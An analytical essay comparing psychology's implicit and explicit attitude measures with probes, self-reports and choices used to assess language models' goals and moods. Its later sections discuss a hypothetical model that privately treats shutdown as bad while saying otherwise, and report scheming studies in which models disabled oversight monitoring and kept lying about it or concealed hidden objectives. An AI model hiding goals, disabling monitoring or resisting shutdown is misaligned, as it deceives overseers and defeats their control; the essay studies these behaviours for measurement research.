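# Implicit and Explicit Attitude Measures as an Analogy for Conflicting Measures of AI Goals

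## What is measured in people and in language models

In social psychology, an attitude is a person's evaluation of something as good or bad. Psychologists measure attitudes in two main ways. An explicit measure is a direct question about the attitude, answered with a rating or a statement. An indirect measure is a test in which the psychologist infers the attitude from the person's performance. The best-known indirect measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a computerised sorting task that Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz published in 1998.

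The two kinds of measure often disagree. Someone may say they feel equally warm towards Black and White Americans and still sort more slowly when Black faces and pleasant words share a key. Psychologists call this a dissociation. They use the word when two measures of supposedly the same thing correlate only weakly, and also when they respond differently to the same cause. Researchers have disagreed since the 1990s over what a dissociation shows about the person.

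Measures of language models can conflict in a similar way. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can estimate some property of the model by fitting a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression, to its activations, or they can ask the model. In *Don't Ask* (2026), Martorell and Bianchi did both with eight models over ten-turn conversations. On average, the models rated themselves happier as the conversations went on, while their scores on a happiness probe fell. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers added a direction representing pain to the activations of several models during a task and afterwards asked the models what had changed, but the models did not report the pain state. In earlier work that this experiment builds on, eight models did no better than chance at reporting interventions that a linear probe could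 detect.

Such conflicts matter because people want to know a model's goals, meaning what it tends to bring about or choose across situations. Self-reports are the easiest evidence to collect, and developers already use them alongside other kinds. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) bases a welfare assessment on the model's self-reports, its behaviour and a set of emotion probes. If these disagree, someone has to interpret the disagreement, as psychologists have long had to do with measures of people's attitudes.

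### The Implicit Association Test

The race version of the IAT uses four categories: Black faces, White faces, pleasant words and unpleasant words. Items appear on a screen one at a time, and the person sorts each one as fast as possible with a left or right key. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji, 2003) sets out the standard sequence of seven blocks. In block 1 the person sorts only faces, and in block 2 only words. Blocks 3 and 4 combine the tasks for 20 practice trials and then 40 more, with White faces and pleasant words on the left key and Black faces and unpleasant words on the right. In block 5 the person sorts only faces again, with the keys swapped. Blocks 6 and 7 combine the tasks with the faces on their new keys, so pleasant words share a key with Black faces. Half the participants get the two pairings in the opposite order, because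 people tend to do better at whichever pairing comes first.

The test is based on the idea that people find it easier to use one key for two categories when they already associate those categories. If someone sorts faster when White faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do, then on this reasoning they associate White more strongly with good.

To see how the scoring works, suppose a respondent makes no errors and averages 820 milliseconds (ms) per item in block 3, where White faces are paired with pleasant words, and 980 ms in block 6, where Black faces are. The difference is 160 ms. Dividing it by the standard deviation of all the respondent's times in those two blocks (a measure of their spread), here 320 ms, gives 0.50. In the longer blocks 4 and 7, the averages are 740 and 860 ms and the standard deviation is 300 ms, which gives 120/300 = 0.40. The score, known as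 D, is the mean of the two quotients, 0.45. A respondent who took twice as long over every item would also score 0.45, because the differences and the standard deviations would both double. The older scoring procedure tended to give slow respondents spuriously extreme scores, and Greenwald and colleagues designed D largely to prevent this.

Before doing this arithmetic, the scorer discards any trial longer than ten seconds, drops respondents who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 ms, and replaces the time on each wrong answer with the block's average time for correct answers plus a 600 ms penalty.

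A D score compares White with Black, so a positive value could come from liking one group, disliking the other, or some of both. Drawing a conclusion about attitudes from the score also requires what Wittenbrink and Schwarz (2007), in *Implicit Measures of Attitudes*, call a bridging assumption, a claim that links the observed response to the attitude behind it. The usual assumption for the IAT is that response times depend on associations. In a chapter of the same book, Wentura and Rothermund instead propose that people respond faster when the two categories on a key are similarly salient (stand out to a similar degree). A category's salience depends on how people evaluate it, but also on other things.

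Other indirect tests rest on different assumptions. In evaluative priming, a person sees a picture or word just before a target word such as "awful" or "pleasant", then classifies the target as good or bad. The psychologist measures whether the first item speeds up the good answers or the bad ones. In the Affect Misattribution Procedure, which Payne and colleagues introduced in 2005, a person briefly sees a picture, then an unfamiliar symbol, often a Chinese character, and judges how pleasant the symbol is. The person's feeling about the picture can influence that judgement.

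### How closely the two kinds of measure agree

Explicit measures are simpler. Greenwald and colleagues used data from a website where visitors could choose one of five statements, from strongly preferring one group to strongly preferring the other, and rate each group from 0 (coldest feelings) to 10 (warmest). They standardised the first answer and the difference between the two ratings, averaged them, and correlated the result with the IAT score.

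Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues (2005), in *A meta-analysis on the correlation between the Implicit Association Test …*, combined 126 studies that had used both implicit and explicit measures. They found a mean correlation of .24, which means the two kinds of measure shared about 6% of their variance (the square of the correlation).

The figure of .24 is already corrected for unreliability in the measures. *What moderates implicit–explicit consistency?* (Hofmann, Gschwendner and colleagues, 2005), a review by some of the same researchers, describes it as the "mean corrected" correlation. Random error lowers any observed correlation, an effect called attenuation, so the average before correction was lower.

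The meta-analysis began from five possible explanations for low correlations. People may shade their answers because they want to look good or to think well of themselves. They may be unable to introspect on whatever the indirect test measures. They may retrieve different things from memory on the two occasions. The two tests may differ in method. Or the two may measure completely independent things. The last explanation fits the results worst, because the average correlation was above zero. Identifiable differences between the studies accounted for about half of the variation among the correlations. In particular, correlations were higher when self-reports were more spontaneous, and also when the two measures corresponded more closely in concept. An IAT that pairs Black and White with good and bad corresponds more closely to a question about relative warmth towards the two groups than to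 a questionnaire about racial policy.

Correlations between implicit and explicit measures were higher for topics on which judges thought people answer from the gut. This is a comparison between topics, so it doesn't show that any one person's two answers converge when that person answers quickly, although Hofmann and colleagues' review also describes experiments that suggest they do. Correlations were not higher for topics that judges thought people introspect about more. If anything, they were lower, which doesn't support the idea that more introspection would bring the two measures closer together, though the judges may have guessed badly about how much people introspect.

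The correlation also varies widely by topic. In a study of 57 topics that Nosek published in 2005, it averaged .36 and ranged from –.05 for attitudes to men and women to .70 for attitudes to abortion. The average may be higher than in the 126 studies partly because Nosek sampled topics broadly, while many of those studies came from laboratories that had picked topics where they expected a dissociation. Nosek's explicit questions also matched the IAT more closely.

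Greenwald and colleagues report results for four topics from the website, each with several thousand respondents:

| Topic of the IAT | Correlation with self-report, older scoring | Correlation with self-report, D score | Estimate for error-free measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush or Gore, US election of 2000 | .69 | .77 to .79 | .85 to .86 |
| Black and White Americans | .29 | .36 | .46 to .47 |
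| Gender and science | .20 | .24 to .25 | .31 to .33 |
| Young and old people | .11 | .17 to .18 | .23 to .24 |

(The ranges cover six slightly different versions of the D score.)

Hofmann and colleagues' review gives a correlation of .86 for the presidential candidates. That figure belongs in the last column because it estimates what the correlation would be if neither measure contained random error. The correlation that Greenwald and colleagues observed was about .08 lower, but still much higher than those for the other topics. The same procedure, on the same website, gave near agreement about Bush and Gore and almost none about age, so the IAT is neither too noisy nor too different in kind from a question to agree with one on some topics.

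The choice of scoring also affects how to interpret the table. Greenwald and colleagues preferred the D score partly because it correlated more highly with self-report. They argued that because weight depends partly on height, measuring height more accurately should raise its correlation with weight. Similarly, a better measure of associations should correlate more with self-report if associations contribute to both. They acknowledged that this reasoning can fail, since a mathematics test full of word problems will correlate more with verbal ability but be a worse test of mathematics. They thought the IAT was more like the height example. The choice of scoring therefore rested partly on an assumption that the two measures share some component, which matters when using these correlations to argue that a single attitude lies behind both.

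### Probes, self-reports and choices in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the model holds a list of numbers for that token. *Before the Choice* (2026) recorded these lists in Google's Gemma 4 31B only at the last token before the answer, which gave 62 lists of 5,376 numbers each.

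To train a probe, a researcher collects texts whose label is known, runs the model on them, and records the activations. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) gives a typical recipe. The researchers took the activations at the final token of each prompt, put every feature on a common scale, and fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label. They repeated this at several layers and kept the layer that did best on examples held back from training. The finished probe is a list of weights **w** and a constant *b*, and its reading for activations **h** is

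score = **w** · **h** + *b*

that is, each activation times its weight, summed, plus the constant. Their probe classified 82% of held-out preference trials correctly.

Martorell and Bianchi built their probes differently. For happiness, they had each model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions twice, once under an instruction to be happy and once under an instruction to be sad. The difference between the average activations in the two conditions, after some rescaling, gave the probe's direction. They did the same for interest, focus and impulsivity. The training material is therefore acted emotion, and they concede that the probes may pick up expressed affect more than a state independent of the conversation. Treating a probe's output as a measure of such a state requires a bridging assumption, as interpreting an IAT score does.

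They collected self-reports by asking the model during the conversation to "rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9". A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and they averaged the digits weighted by these probabilities instead of sampling one digit. If a model gave probability 0.5 to the digit 6, 0.3 to 7 and 0.2 to 8, the rating would be 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.7. They deleted the question and its answer before continuing the conversation.

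The agreement between probe and rating depended heavily on when the probe was read. On average, the probe explained 2.0% of the variance in the rating when read over the response before the question, and 13.6% when read at the token where the answer begins. These averages somewhat overstate the agreement, because they include only the combinations of model and emotion with a statistically significant positive link (13 of 32 before the question and 19 of 32 after it). The later reading also comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so the probe may partly be picking up the number the model is about to give.

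Choices are the third kind of measure. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, showed models two tasks at a time and let them pick the one to complete. From many such picks they estimated a utility for each task, a number chosen so that the differences between tasks best account for which one wins. In a common version of such models, the probability of choosing A over B is

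P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^–(u_A – u_B))

so that equal utilities give an even chance and a utility gap of 1 gives A about 73% of the picks. Gilg and colleagues then trained a probe on 4,000 tasks to predict the utilities from activations. On tasks it had not seen, its predictions correlated at .87 with the utilities of Gemma 3 27B and at .94 with those of Qwen 3.5 122B.

These correlations are much higher than any in Martorell and Bianchi's results, but the two studies fitted their probes differently. Gilg and colleagues fitted the probe to choices and then used it to predict choices in new cases. Martorell and Bianchi fitted theirs to acted moods and compared it with ratings that were not used in the fitting. The high correlations in Gilg and colleagues' study show that the activations contain information about choice in a simple form, but not that a model's statements would agree with its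 choices or its activations.

Researchers also compare what models say they prefer with what they choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) measures stated preferences by asking a model which of two values matters more in the abstract, then calculating the share of comparisons each value wins. It measures revealed preferences with 3,000 moral dilemmas. Each decision counts as a win for some values and a loss for others, and the values are ranked by Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. A choice in a written dilemma has no consequences for the model. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used a stricter test, requiring twenty models from ten providers to carry out the tasks they chose.

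### Where the likeness is loose

An IAT score is based on behaviour, because a computer times a person's key presses. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) describe measures like it as resting on behaviour that people can control less easily than their answers to questions. A linear probe requires no response from the model, so its closer human counterpart is a brain scan from which a researcher decodes some state. Wittenbrink and Schwarz class brain and physiological measures separately from response-time tests, and warn that neural and psychological processes are unlikely to match one to one. The same caution applies to a direction in a model's activations labelled "happiness".

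Some tests for models resemble the IAT more closely, but only on the surface. In one word-association test, the model assigns words to names that stand for two social groups. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) gives the test a human version as well, in a study of attitudes to a way of speaking that young people of many backgrounds share in Dutch cities. The paper points out that a human participant would have to give the answer outright and could think about it as much as they liked. The test hides its purpose but doesn't show that the answer is automatic, so the paper suggests calling it indirect rather than implicit.

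Models have a large advantage over people as research subjects because a researcher can run them again from exactly the same state, with or without a given question. *Before the Choice* checked each recording of activations with 20 bit-for-bit replays. Martorell and Bianchi used reruns to measure how asking the model for a rating affected their probe. They compared the probe's reading at the start of the model's answer with its reading at the start of the model's next message in a copy of the conversation without the question. The readings differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response, with no mention of feelings, moved the probe by the same amount. Researchers can't rerun a person this way, and earlier tests can affect a person's later results. Greenwald and colleagues found that visitors who had taken an IAT before got less extreme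 scores, with correlations between prior experience and score from about –.02 to –.21 depending on the topic.

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a chosen direction to its activations and observing how the output changes. In Gemma 3 27B, Gilg and colleagues added their preference direction to one task in a pair and subtracted it from the other. The model chose the first task in about 1% of trials at one extreme of steering and about 99% at the other, while random directions of the same size had no effect. Steering along Martorell and Bianchi's probes moved ratings in the expected direction in 25 of 32 cases. Such results show that a direction has some causal role, which a correlation alone cannot show, but they do not guarantee that the model ordinarily uses that direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the directions that steered best differed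 from those that best detected the concept in all six cases under the main test, by an amount that depended on the concept.

Researchers can also inspect a language model's internal workings more directly than a brain's. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the process that leads from a list of options to a choice as directly observable, whereas in people economists would have to infer it from the choices. This access is useful, but it gives researchers thousands of numbers per token and doesn't settle which of them should count as preferences.

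The correlations are computed over different kinds of cases. A human implicit–explicit correlation is computed across people, and shows whether those who score higher on the IAT also report a stronger preference. Martorell and Bianchi's figures are computed across moments in conversations within each model, Gilg and colleagues' across tasks, and those in *Mind the Gap* across the values that each model ranks. One could also correlate across models, with each model as a single respondent. A correlation depends on how much the cases vary as well as on how the two measures relate. Greenwald and colleagues note that height and weight may correlate almost perfectly among newborns and much less among professional football players, whose heights vary little. So the 2.0% of variance in *Don't Ask*, which would correspond to a correlation of roughly .14, can't be compared directly with the .24 from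 the meta-analysis, and the two numbers don't show that models know themselves less well than people do.

The IAT concerns people's evaluations of groups and objects. In language models, Martorell and Bianchi measured something like mood, while Gilg and colleagues measured preferences among tasks, which are closer to goals. A model might have a stable ranking of tasks but no stable mood, or the reverse.

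Psychologists have explained the gap between people's implicit and explicit measures in three ways, each of which may have a counterpart in models. On the two-attitudes view, a person can hold two different evaluations of the same thing at once, and each kind of measure detects one of them. On the one-attitude view, both measures reflect a single evaluation, and they differ because of noise, badly matched tests, or people editing their answers before giving them. On the two-process view, quick association and considered judgement work on the same material but can produce different answers, so a person need not have two stored attitudes.

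## The view that people hold two attitudes

Social psychologists long assumed that a person has one attitude towards a thing at a time and can report it. On this view, someone who changes their mind replaces the old attitude with a new one. Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler argued in 2000 that a new attitude can override the old one without erasing it, leaving the person with both. The old attitude comes to mind automatically, but the new one takes effort to retrieve, so it governs what the person says or does only when they have the capacity and motivation to retrieve it.

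Suppose Anna grows up among adults who speak with contempt about a neighbouring ethnic group. By twelve, she feels a mild dislike whenever someone mentions the group. At university she makes friends who belong to it, decides the contempt was unjust, and comes to think well of the group. On a scale from –5 to +5, say her childhood evaluation is –2 and her adult one is +3. When Anna fills in a questionnaire without time pressure, she retrieves the adult evaluation 95% of the time and the childhood one otherwise, so her average answer is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × (–2) = 2.75. Later she has to judge members of the group in a hurry while keeping track of something else, and she retrieves the adult evaluation only 40% of the time. Her average falls to 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (–2) = 0.

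Neither of Anna's evaluations has changed. Four in ten of her hurried judgements were warm and six in ten were hostile, so a researcher who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that she had become neutral. This assumes that one evaluation completely overrides the other. If the two blended, her hurried answers would look much like those of someone with a single lukewarm attitude. An IAT, which makes people answer fast, would mostly measure the childhood evaluation, so its result would differ from her questionnaire answers even though she had answered honestly. If many people are like Anna, studies that used only questionnaires have exaggerated how easily attitudes change.

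An older account of prejudice, as described by Gregg, Seibt and Banaji (2006), went further and held that egalitarians and bigots share the automatic attitudes they acquired while growing up and differ only in their conscious ones. Later experiments cast doubt on this, because automatic attitudes do not come to mind in everyone, and attention and motivation affect whether they do. That result is compatible with the two-attitudes view, which requires only that some people keep an older evaluation. But the result does mean that researchers can't assume Anna still has hers just because of where she grew up.

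### The case for a second attitude

Wilson and Dunn (2004) argue in *Self-Knowledge* that implicit and explicit measures disagree even about fruit and bugs, where few people have anything to hide. This is a good reply to the obvious alternative, that people have one attitude and sometimes hide it, but the measures could still disagree because they are noisy or badly matched.

Other evidence for this view concerns self-esteem. People tend to prefer the letters in their own names, and psychologists use the strength of this preference as an indirect measure of self-esteem. Koole and colleagues found in 2001 that the preference was related to people's explicit descriptions of themselves only when they gave those descriptions quickly or while mentally occupied. That fits the two-attitudes view, which holds that people fall back on their automatic evaluation when they can't retrieve their considered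 one. The preference also disappeared when people thought about their reasons for liking the letters, so deliberation can affect an indirect measure too.

Wilson and Dunn see the same pattern in perception. When asked how steep a hill is, people usually overestimate, and joggers overestimate more after a long run. But when they set a tilt board to match the slope, they are accurate, even after the run. This supports the idea that the mind can produce two answers at once, but it is weaker support for two *stored* evaluations, because the joggers may work out both answers on the spot.

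Wilson and Dunn hold that both attitudes are real and direct different kinds of behaviour. Indirect measures therefore don't reveal a person's one true attitude, which some of their users had hoped to find behind what people say. Anna's childhood dislike may show in her posture and her adult view in how she votes. On this account her adult view is sincere, and her dislike is more than noise in the test.

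Motives resemble goals more closely than attitudes do. In the Thematic Apperception Test, people make up stories about photographs, and researchers score the stories for themes such as achievement, affiliation and power. These scores correlate only weakly with what people say about the same motives. Wilson and Dunn acknowledge that poor measures could explain this, but McClelland and colleagues argued in 1989 that the stories measure implicit motives, which influence behaviour without conscious effort, while self-reports measure "self-attributed motives", which guide more deliberate action. In a later experiment, Schultheiss and Brunstein had some participants listen to a detailed description of a coming situation, such as a competitive video game, and imagine how they would feel in it. These participants' implicit and explicit motives corresponded closely, while those of the control group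 were unrelated. If that result is right, people can learn something about an implicit motive by imagining a situation that would engage it, even if they can't inspect the motive directly.

### What a dissociation can mean

Psychologists use the word "dissociation" for claims of very different strength. In a 2008 chapter, Greenwald and Nosek described a range of these claims. The most mundane is a weak correlation between related measures, and the most exotic is a split in consciousness, as if two people unaware of each other shared a brain. They focused on a claim between these extremes, which they called structural dissociation, that one brain contains separate representations that presumably work independently. A dissociation can also be one of process, in which the same stored evaluation is used differently in two measures.

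The two-attitudes view is a claim about how the mind is organised. In *The Meta–Cognitive Model (MCM) of Attitudes*, Petty, Briñol and DeMarree (2007) identify three assumptions that its supporters commonly make. The first is that people store the two attitudes separately, perhaps in different areas of the brain. The second is that the implicit attitude comes from simple association and the explicit one from thinking about arguments. The third is that each attitude guides behaviour in its own kind of situation. Evidence that the attitudes guide behaviour in different situations is not necessarily evidence that people store them separately.

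A weak correlation is poor evidence for separate structures. Karpinski and Hilton (2001), in *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, point out that nearly everyone prefers flowers to insects, both on the IAT and when asked. With so little variation between people, even two measures of one attitude might correlate weakly. To rule out this and other explanations, they had students rate the individual flowers and insects in the test as well as the two categories. They still found no correlation and took this as support for two independent constructs. However, the two studies had only 43 and 28 participants, and samples that small would usually miss a true correlation of .24, the average in the later meta-analysis.

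The psychologist Fazio argued in 2007 that an answer to a question is verbal behaviour. It starts from the attitude that comes to mind automatically, but a motivated person with time to think may move away from that attitude. Finding that people's considered answers differ from their IAT scores, even in a larger sample, therefore doesn't show that the considered answers were already in memory. Anna could have one stored evaluation, –2, and work out a +3 from her friendships and principles each time she is asked.

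Petty and colleagues describe a single structure that would give opposite results on the two measures. In their model, a person can link one thing to both good and bad, and can tag either link as true or false. For example, a smoker who has come to reject their old liking for cigarettes might link smoking to good with a strength of 0.8 and the tag "false", and to bad with a strength of 0.5 and the tag "true". The tags take longer to retrieve than the links, so a fast test mostly misses them and gives 0.8 – 0.5 = +0.3. A considered answer leaves out the rejected link and gives –0.5. If the smoker is too hurried to retrieve the tag, the old liking returns, as the two-attitudes view also predicts.

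Under the model, an indirect measure also need not reveal the older attitude. Suppose another smoker sees disgusting photographs in an advertising campaign, starts to feel uneasy when opening a packet, and then dismisses the campaign as manipulative. The indirect measure would pick up the new unease, while the smoker's considered answer would still express the old liking. So a researcher needs evidence beyond the type of measure to tell which evaluation came first.

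A dissociation doesn't show that either attitude is unconscious. Anna, for example, may know that she still flinches. Fazio notes that no implicit measure tests whether people are aware of the attitude. Wilson and his co-authors didn't require an implicit attitude to be unconscious either. According to Wilson and Dunn, they thought that awareness of the attitude varied, and they stressed that people don't know where it came from and can't stop it from coming to mind.

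Supporters can also make the more modest claim that it is useful for research to assume two constructs, which is how Bar-Anan and Vianello define the view in *A multi-method multi-trait test of the dual-attitude perspective*. Schimmack, however, finds little or no evidence in *The Implicit Association Test* that the IAT measures a distinct implicit construct. Even if the distinction is useful, that would not show that the mind stores the two constructs separately.

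### Two sets of evaluations in a language model

The view is easy to apply to language models because developers train them in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, which requires it to predict what writers praise and condemn. Post-training then teaches it to respond as an assistant with a particular character. On the two-attitudes view, pretraining gives the model one set of evaluations, post-training adds another without removing the first, and different measures detect different sets.

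Suppose a model is pretrained on many stories about machines that resist being switched off, then post-trained to accept being switched off. Asked directly, the model says it doesn't mind. A probe of its activations, or its choices in an unfamiliar task, might still indicate that it treats being switched off as bad. If the model's goals are unitary, at least one of these results must be misleading, for instance because of measurement error or because the model edited its report. If it has two sets of evaluations, both results could be accurate, and the disagreement would show that its goals are not unitary. A developer would then need to know which situations bring out each set. Calling one set the model's true goals would be the same mistake as calling Anna's childhood dislike her true attitude.

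The view makes four predictions:

| Prediction | For a person | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Each measure is stable | The questionnaire and the IAT keep giving the same two conflicting results | Self-reports and probe scores keep disagreeing in the same way when the wording changes |
| Each changes separately | An argument changes the considered answer but not the IAT score | Further training changes what the model says about a goal but not its probe score, or the reverse |
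| Each predicts different behaviour | The questionnaire predicts considered decisions, and the IAT predicts spontaneous reactions | Self-reports predict ordinary behaviour as an assistant, and the probe predicts behaviour in situations that post-training hardly covered |
| The older evaluation returns when the newer is blocked | Hurry or distraction brings back the childhood evaluation | Weakening the effects of post-training brings back the evaluation from pretraining |

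Stability matters because two noisy measures of a single goal would also disagree, but their disagreement would vary from one test to the next. Rerunning a model on exactly the same input does not test stability, so the researcher has to vary the wording, the order of the options and the surrounding conversation.

The model of Petty and colleagues also allows the two measures to change separately, so separate change is weaker evidence for two attitudes than it looks. In their model, rejecting an old evaluation would mainly change the considered answer, while acquiring a new one and immediately rejecting it would mainly change the automatic measure. Karpinski and Hilton found that exposing people to new associations changed their IAT scores but not their explicit attitudes. They concluded that the IAT may register associations people have encountered, whether or not they endorse them. The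 same possibility is hard to avoid with language models, because a model trained on stories about rebellious machines has to represent what those machines want in order to predict the next line. A probe could detect that knowledge even if the model had no tendency to resist being switched off.

The third prediction follows from Wilson's proposal that explicit attitudes shape well-considered responses. Dovidio, Kawakami and Gaertner (2002) take up this proposal in research on how White people behave in interracial interactions. Wilson and Dunn describe a similar division in self-esteem. In an interview about emotional health, the explicit measure was related to the anxiety people reported, and the implicit measure to the anxiety interviewers saw in their manner. The corresponding result for a model would be a probe that correctly predicts choices that the model's self-reports get wrong. The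 probe would have to be fitted to something other than those choices. Gilg and colleagues fitted theirs to a model's present choices, so its accuracy can't show whether the model also retains an older set of evaluations.

Researchers can test the fourth prediction more directly in models than in people. Nobody measured Anna's attitude when she was twelve, but developers can keep a copy of a model from before post-training and record how it ranks outcomes. If they weaken the effects of post-training in the finished model, its choices should move back towards that ranking. A move towards random choices would show only that they had damaged the model.

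It is harder to say what would block the newer evaluation in a model than in a person. A person in a hurry has less time to retrieve it, but a model that must answer at once still passes the prompt through every layer. Researchers could limit how much the model writes before answering, give it text outside the usual assistant format, or steer its activations, but these methods may not block the same thing. The model also may not have a single earlier evaluation. A pretrained model can continue an essay by someone who fears being switched off or one by someone who finds that fear absurd, so its ranking of outcomes may depend heavily on the prompt.

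A model also has no separate store for a second set of evaluations, because post-training usually adjusts the same weights that pretraining produced. A claim that the model is structured to hold two attitudes therefore has to be about how those weights work. Evidence for it would be two components inside the model that each carry their own evaluation of the same outcome and that researchers could alter one at a time.

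## The view that there is one attitude, badly measured or edited

Fazio's alternative to a second stored attitude is the MODE model, which he first set out in 1990. The name stands for "Motivation and Opportunity as Determinants", because these two factors determine how directly an attitude guides behavior. In *Implicit and Explicit Measures of Attitudes*, Olson and Fazio define an attitude as an association in memory between an object and the person's evaluation of it. These associations vary in strength, from the word "cockroach", which brings up dislike at once for most people, to a particular office window pane, which brings up nothing. Anyone asked to rate the window pane must make up an answer on the spot.

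If the association is strong, seeing the object automatically activates the evaluation, which is the starting point for whatever the person does next. Motivation is any reason to think again before responding, such as wanting to be accurate or to avoid prejudice. Opportunity is the time and mental capacity to do it. Moving away from the starting point requires both, and Olson and Fazio compare opportunity to a gate that controls how much effect motivation can have.

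In a 1995 experiment, Schuette and Fazio asked people to judge the quality of studies on whether the death penalty deters crime. Some participants had first expressed their own view of the death penalty several times, which makes an attitude come to mind more readily. These participants tended to rate a study more highly when it agreed with them. The bias disappeared when the experimenters told participants that their judgements would be made public and compared with an expert panel's. Everyone had plenty of time, so the difference came from motivation.

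Fazio regards a questionnaire answer as behaviour too, so the same account applies to explicit measures. Olson and Fazio therefore use "implicit" and "explicit" only to describe measures. They object to the phrases "implicit attitude" and "explicit attitude" because these suggest that a person has one of each.

### The same reaction with different answers

Suppose Ben and Carla both have an automatic reaction of –2 to an ethnic group, on a scale from –5 to +5. Ben sees nothing wrong with his reaction. Carla thinks hers is unfair and wants to raise her answer by 3 points. A simple way to put the model into numbers is

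answer = automatic evaluation + opportunity × intended adjustment

where opportunity runs from 0 to 1. With unlimited time, Ben answers –2 and Carla answers –2 + 1 × 3 = +1. If Carla is distracted and has only a third of the opportunity, she answers –1. An ideal indirect test would leave no room for adjustment and give both of them the same score. Now add Dev, whose automatic reaction is +1 and who sees no reason to adjust it. The questionnaire groups Carla with Dev, while the indirect test groups her with Ben.

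People can also overcorrect their answers. In 1997, Dunton and Fazio compared a priming measure with the Modern Racism Scale, a questionnaire about Black Americans. Among people with little concern about acting prejudiced, the two measures agreed. Among the most concerned, people with negative automatic reactions gave less prejudiced answers than people with positive ones. Carla would likewise come out warmer than Dev if she added 5 points. Olson and Fazio infer that people generally know about their automatic reactions, since they could hardly correct for them otherwise. The inference is reasonable, because if people had just answered generously whatever their reactions, everyone's answers would have risen alike.

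Carla may have adjusted her answer out of fairness and be ready to defend it, so "editing" covers sincere correction as well as concealment. Under this model, another explanation for Koole and colleagues' finding about self-esteem is that hurried people have no time to adjust the only evaluation they have.

One of Fazio's own arguments is a problem for the single-attitude view. In *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations*, he criticises psychologists who think people construct every attitude afresh. A child who keeps counting two balls and two more eventually remembers that the total is four, and he sees no reason why evaluations should be different. But then Carla, after working out +1 many times, should remember that too, and she would have two stored evaluations. Fazio could reply that repeated reflection changes the single association, but then her automatic reaction should gradually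 rise towards +1, and it would be hard to explain why some people's two answers differ for decades.

### Editing and mismeasurement

The one-attitude view has an editing version and a measurement version. In the editing version, which the MODE model describes, people alter their self-reports before giving them. In the measurement version, people report as well as they can, but random error and mismatched tests hide the agreement between the implicit and explicit measures. One test might lead people to sort photographs by race while the other leads them to think about occupation. The two versions are compatible, and Olson and Fazio accept that mismatched tests cause some dissociations.

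Schimmack defends the view that there is one attitude, badly measured, in *No Discriminant Validity of Implicit and Explicit Prejudice Measures*, a reanalysis of data that Cunningham, Preacher and Banaji published in 2001. On four occasions, 93 students had completed the Modern Racism Scale, two forms of the IAT and a priming task. The original analysis treated implicit and explicit attitudes as separate but related. Schimmack instead assumed a single attitude behind all the measures and estimated how strongly each one reflected it. The average loadings (correlations with the assumed attitude) were .40 for the questionnaire, .47 for the standard IAT and .29 for priming. If the questionnaire and the standard IAT share only this attitude, the model predicts a weak correlation between them, about .40 × .47 = .19.

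Schimmack concludes that a single attitude fits the data better than two. That is true of the early versions of the model, but the final, simpler version fits only about as well as the original analysis. Data from 93 students can't determine whether there is one attitude or two, but they do show that one is enough to explain correlations this low.

### A model with one goal and a reason to hide it

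The editing version applies most directly to a language model that schemes. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda". Its example is a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and then covers their tracks. The trader's records conflict with the trades, but both serve the same aim of making money.

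*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, 2025) lists what a model needs to scheme. It must have a goal and be able to pursue it coherently, understand that its developers didn't intend the goal and would interfere if they saw the model pursuing it, and conclude that it should therefore undermine them. In MODE terms, the expected interference provides the motivation, and the model's control over its own answers the opportunity.

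A scheming model hides a goal because it would be less likely to achieve that goal if people knew about it, so the lie serves the goal. A probe that detected the goal would conflict with the model's self-report even if the model had only one goal. A gap between probe and self-report therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's goals are divided.

Experiments in which researchers supply the goal illustrate the point. Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, told a model to put public transport ahead of general traffic flow. The model then came across a message in which its developers said they preferred the opposite and were monitoring it. Claude 3 Opus sometimes disabled the monitoring. When the researchers later asked models about such actions, Opus usually admitted them, but OpenAI's o1 kept up the deception in over 85% of cases. *Spilling the Beans*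 (2025) tested whether models would also lie about the goal itself. Researchers gave models a hidden objective in the prompt, had them carry out a task, and then asked them multiple-choice questions, including whether they had a hidden objective. In one condition, the prompt also supplied an innocent decoy objective to use as an excuse. The assigned objective is enough to explain a false answer in such a test, without a second set of evaluations.

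However, a model that conceals one goal may also have others. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith considers "mixed models" that scheme only in part, and compares them to an employee who likes good performance reviews for their own sake but also wants the money. Carla's case is mixed in a different way. She has one attitude towards the group, but she adjusts it because she also values fairness. A model might likewise shade its report of one goal because it also aims to please the user. It would then have a single evaluation of the thing in question but more than one goal.

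A gap between measures also doesn't show that a model is scheming. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Nim produced a "sentence" of 16 signs, but it consisted of repeated requests for an orange and had no grammar. Researchers had failed to ask whether the animals were just signing until they got what they wanted. A model may likewise give a false self-report simply because training rewarded that answer. According to *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), Anthropic stresses in its system cards that models' self-reports may mainly reflect training pressures. Training has edited such a report, but the model need not have any motive for giving it.

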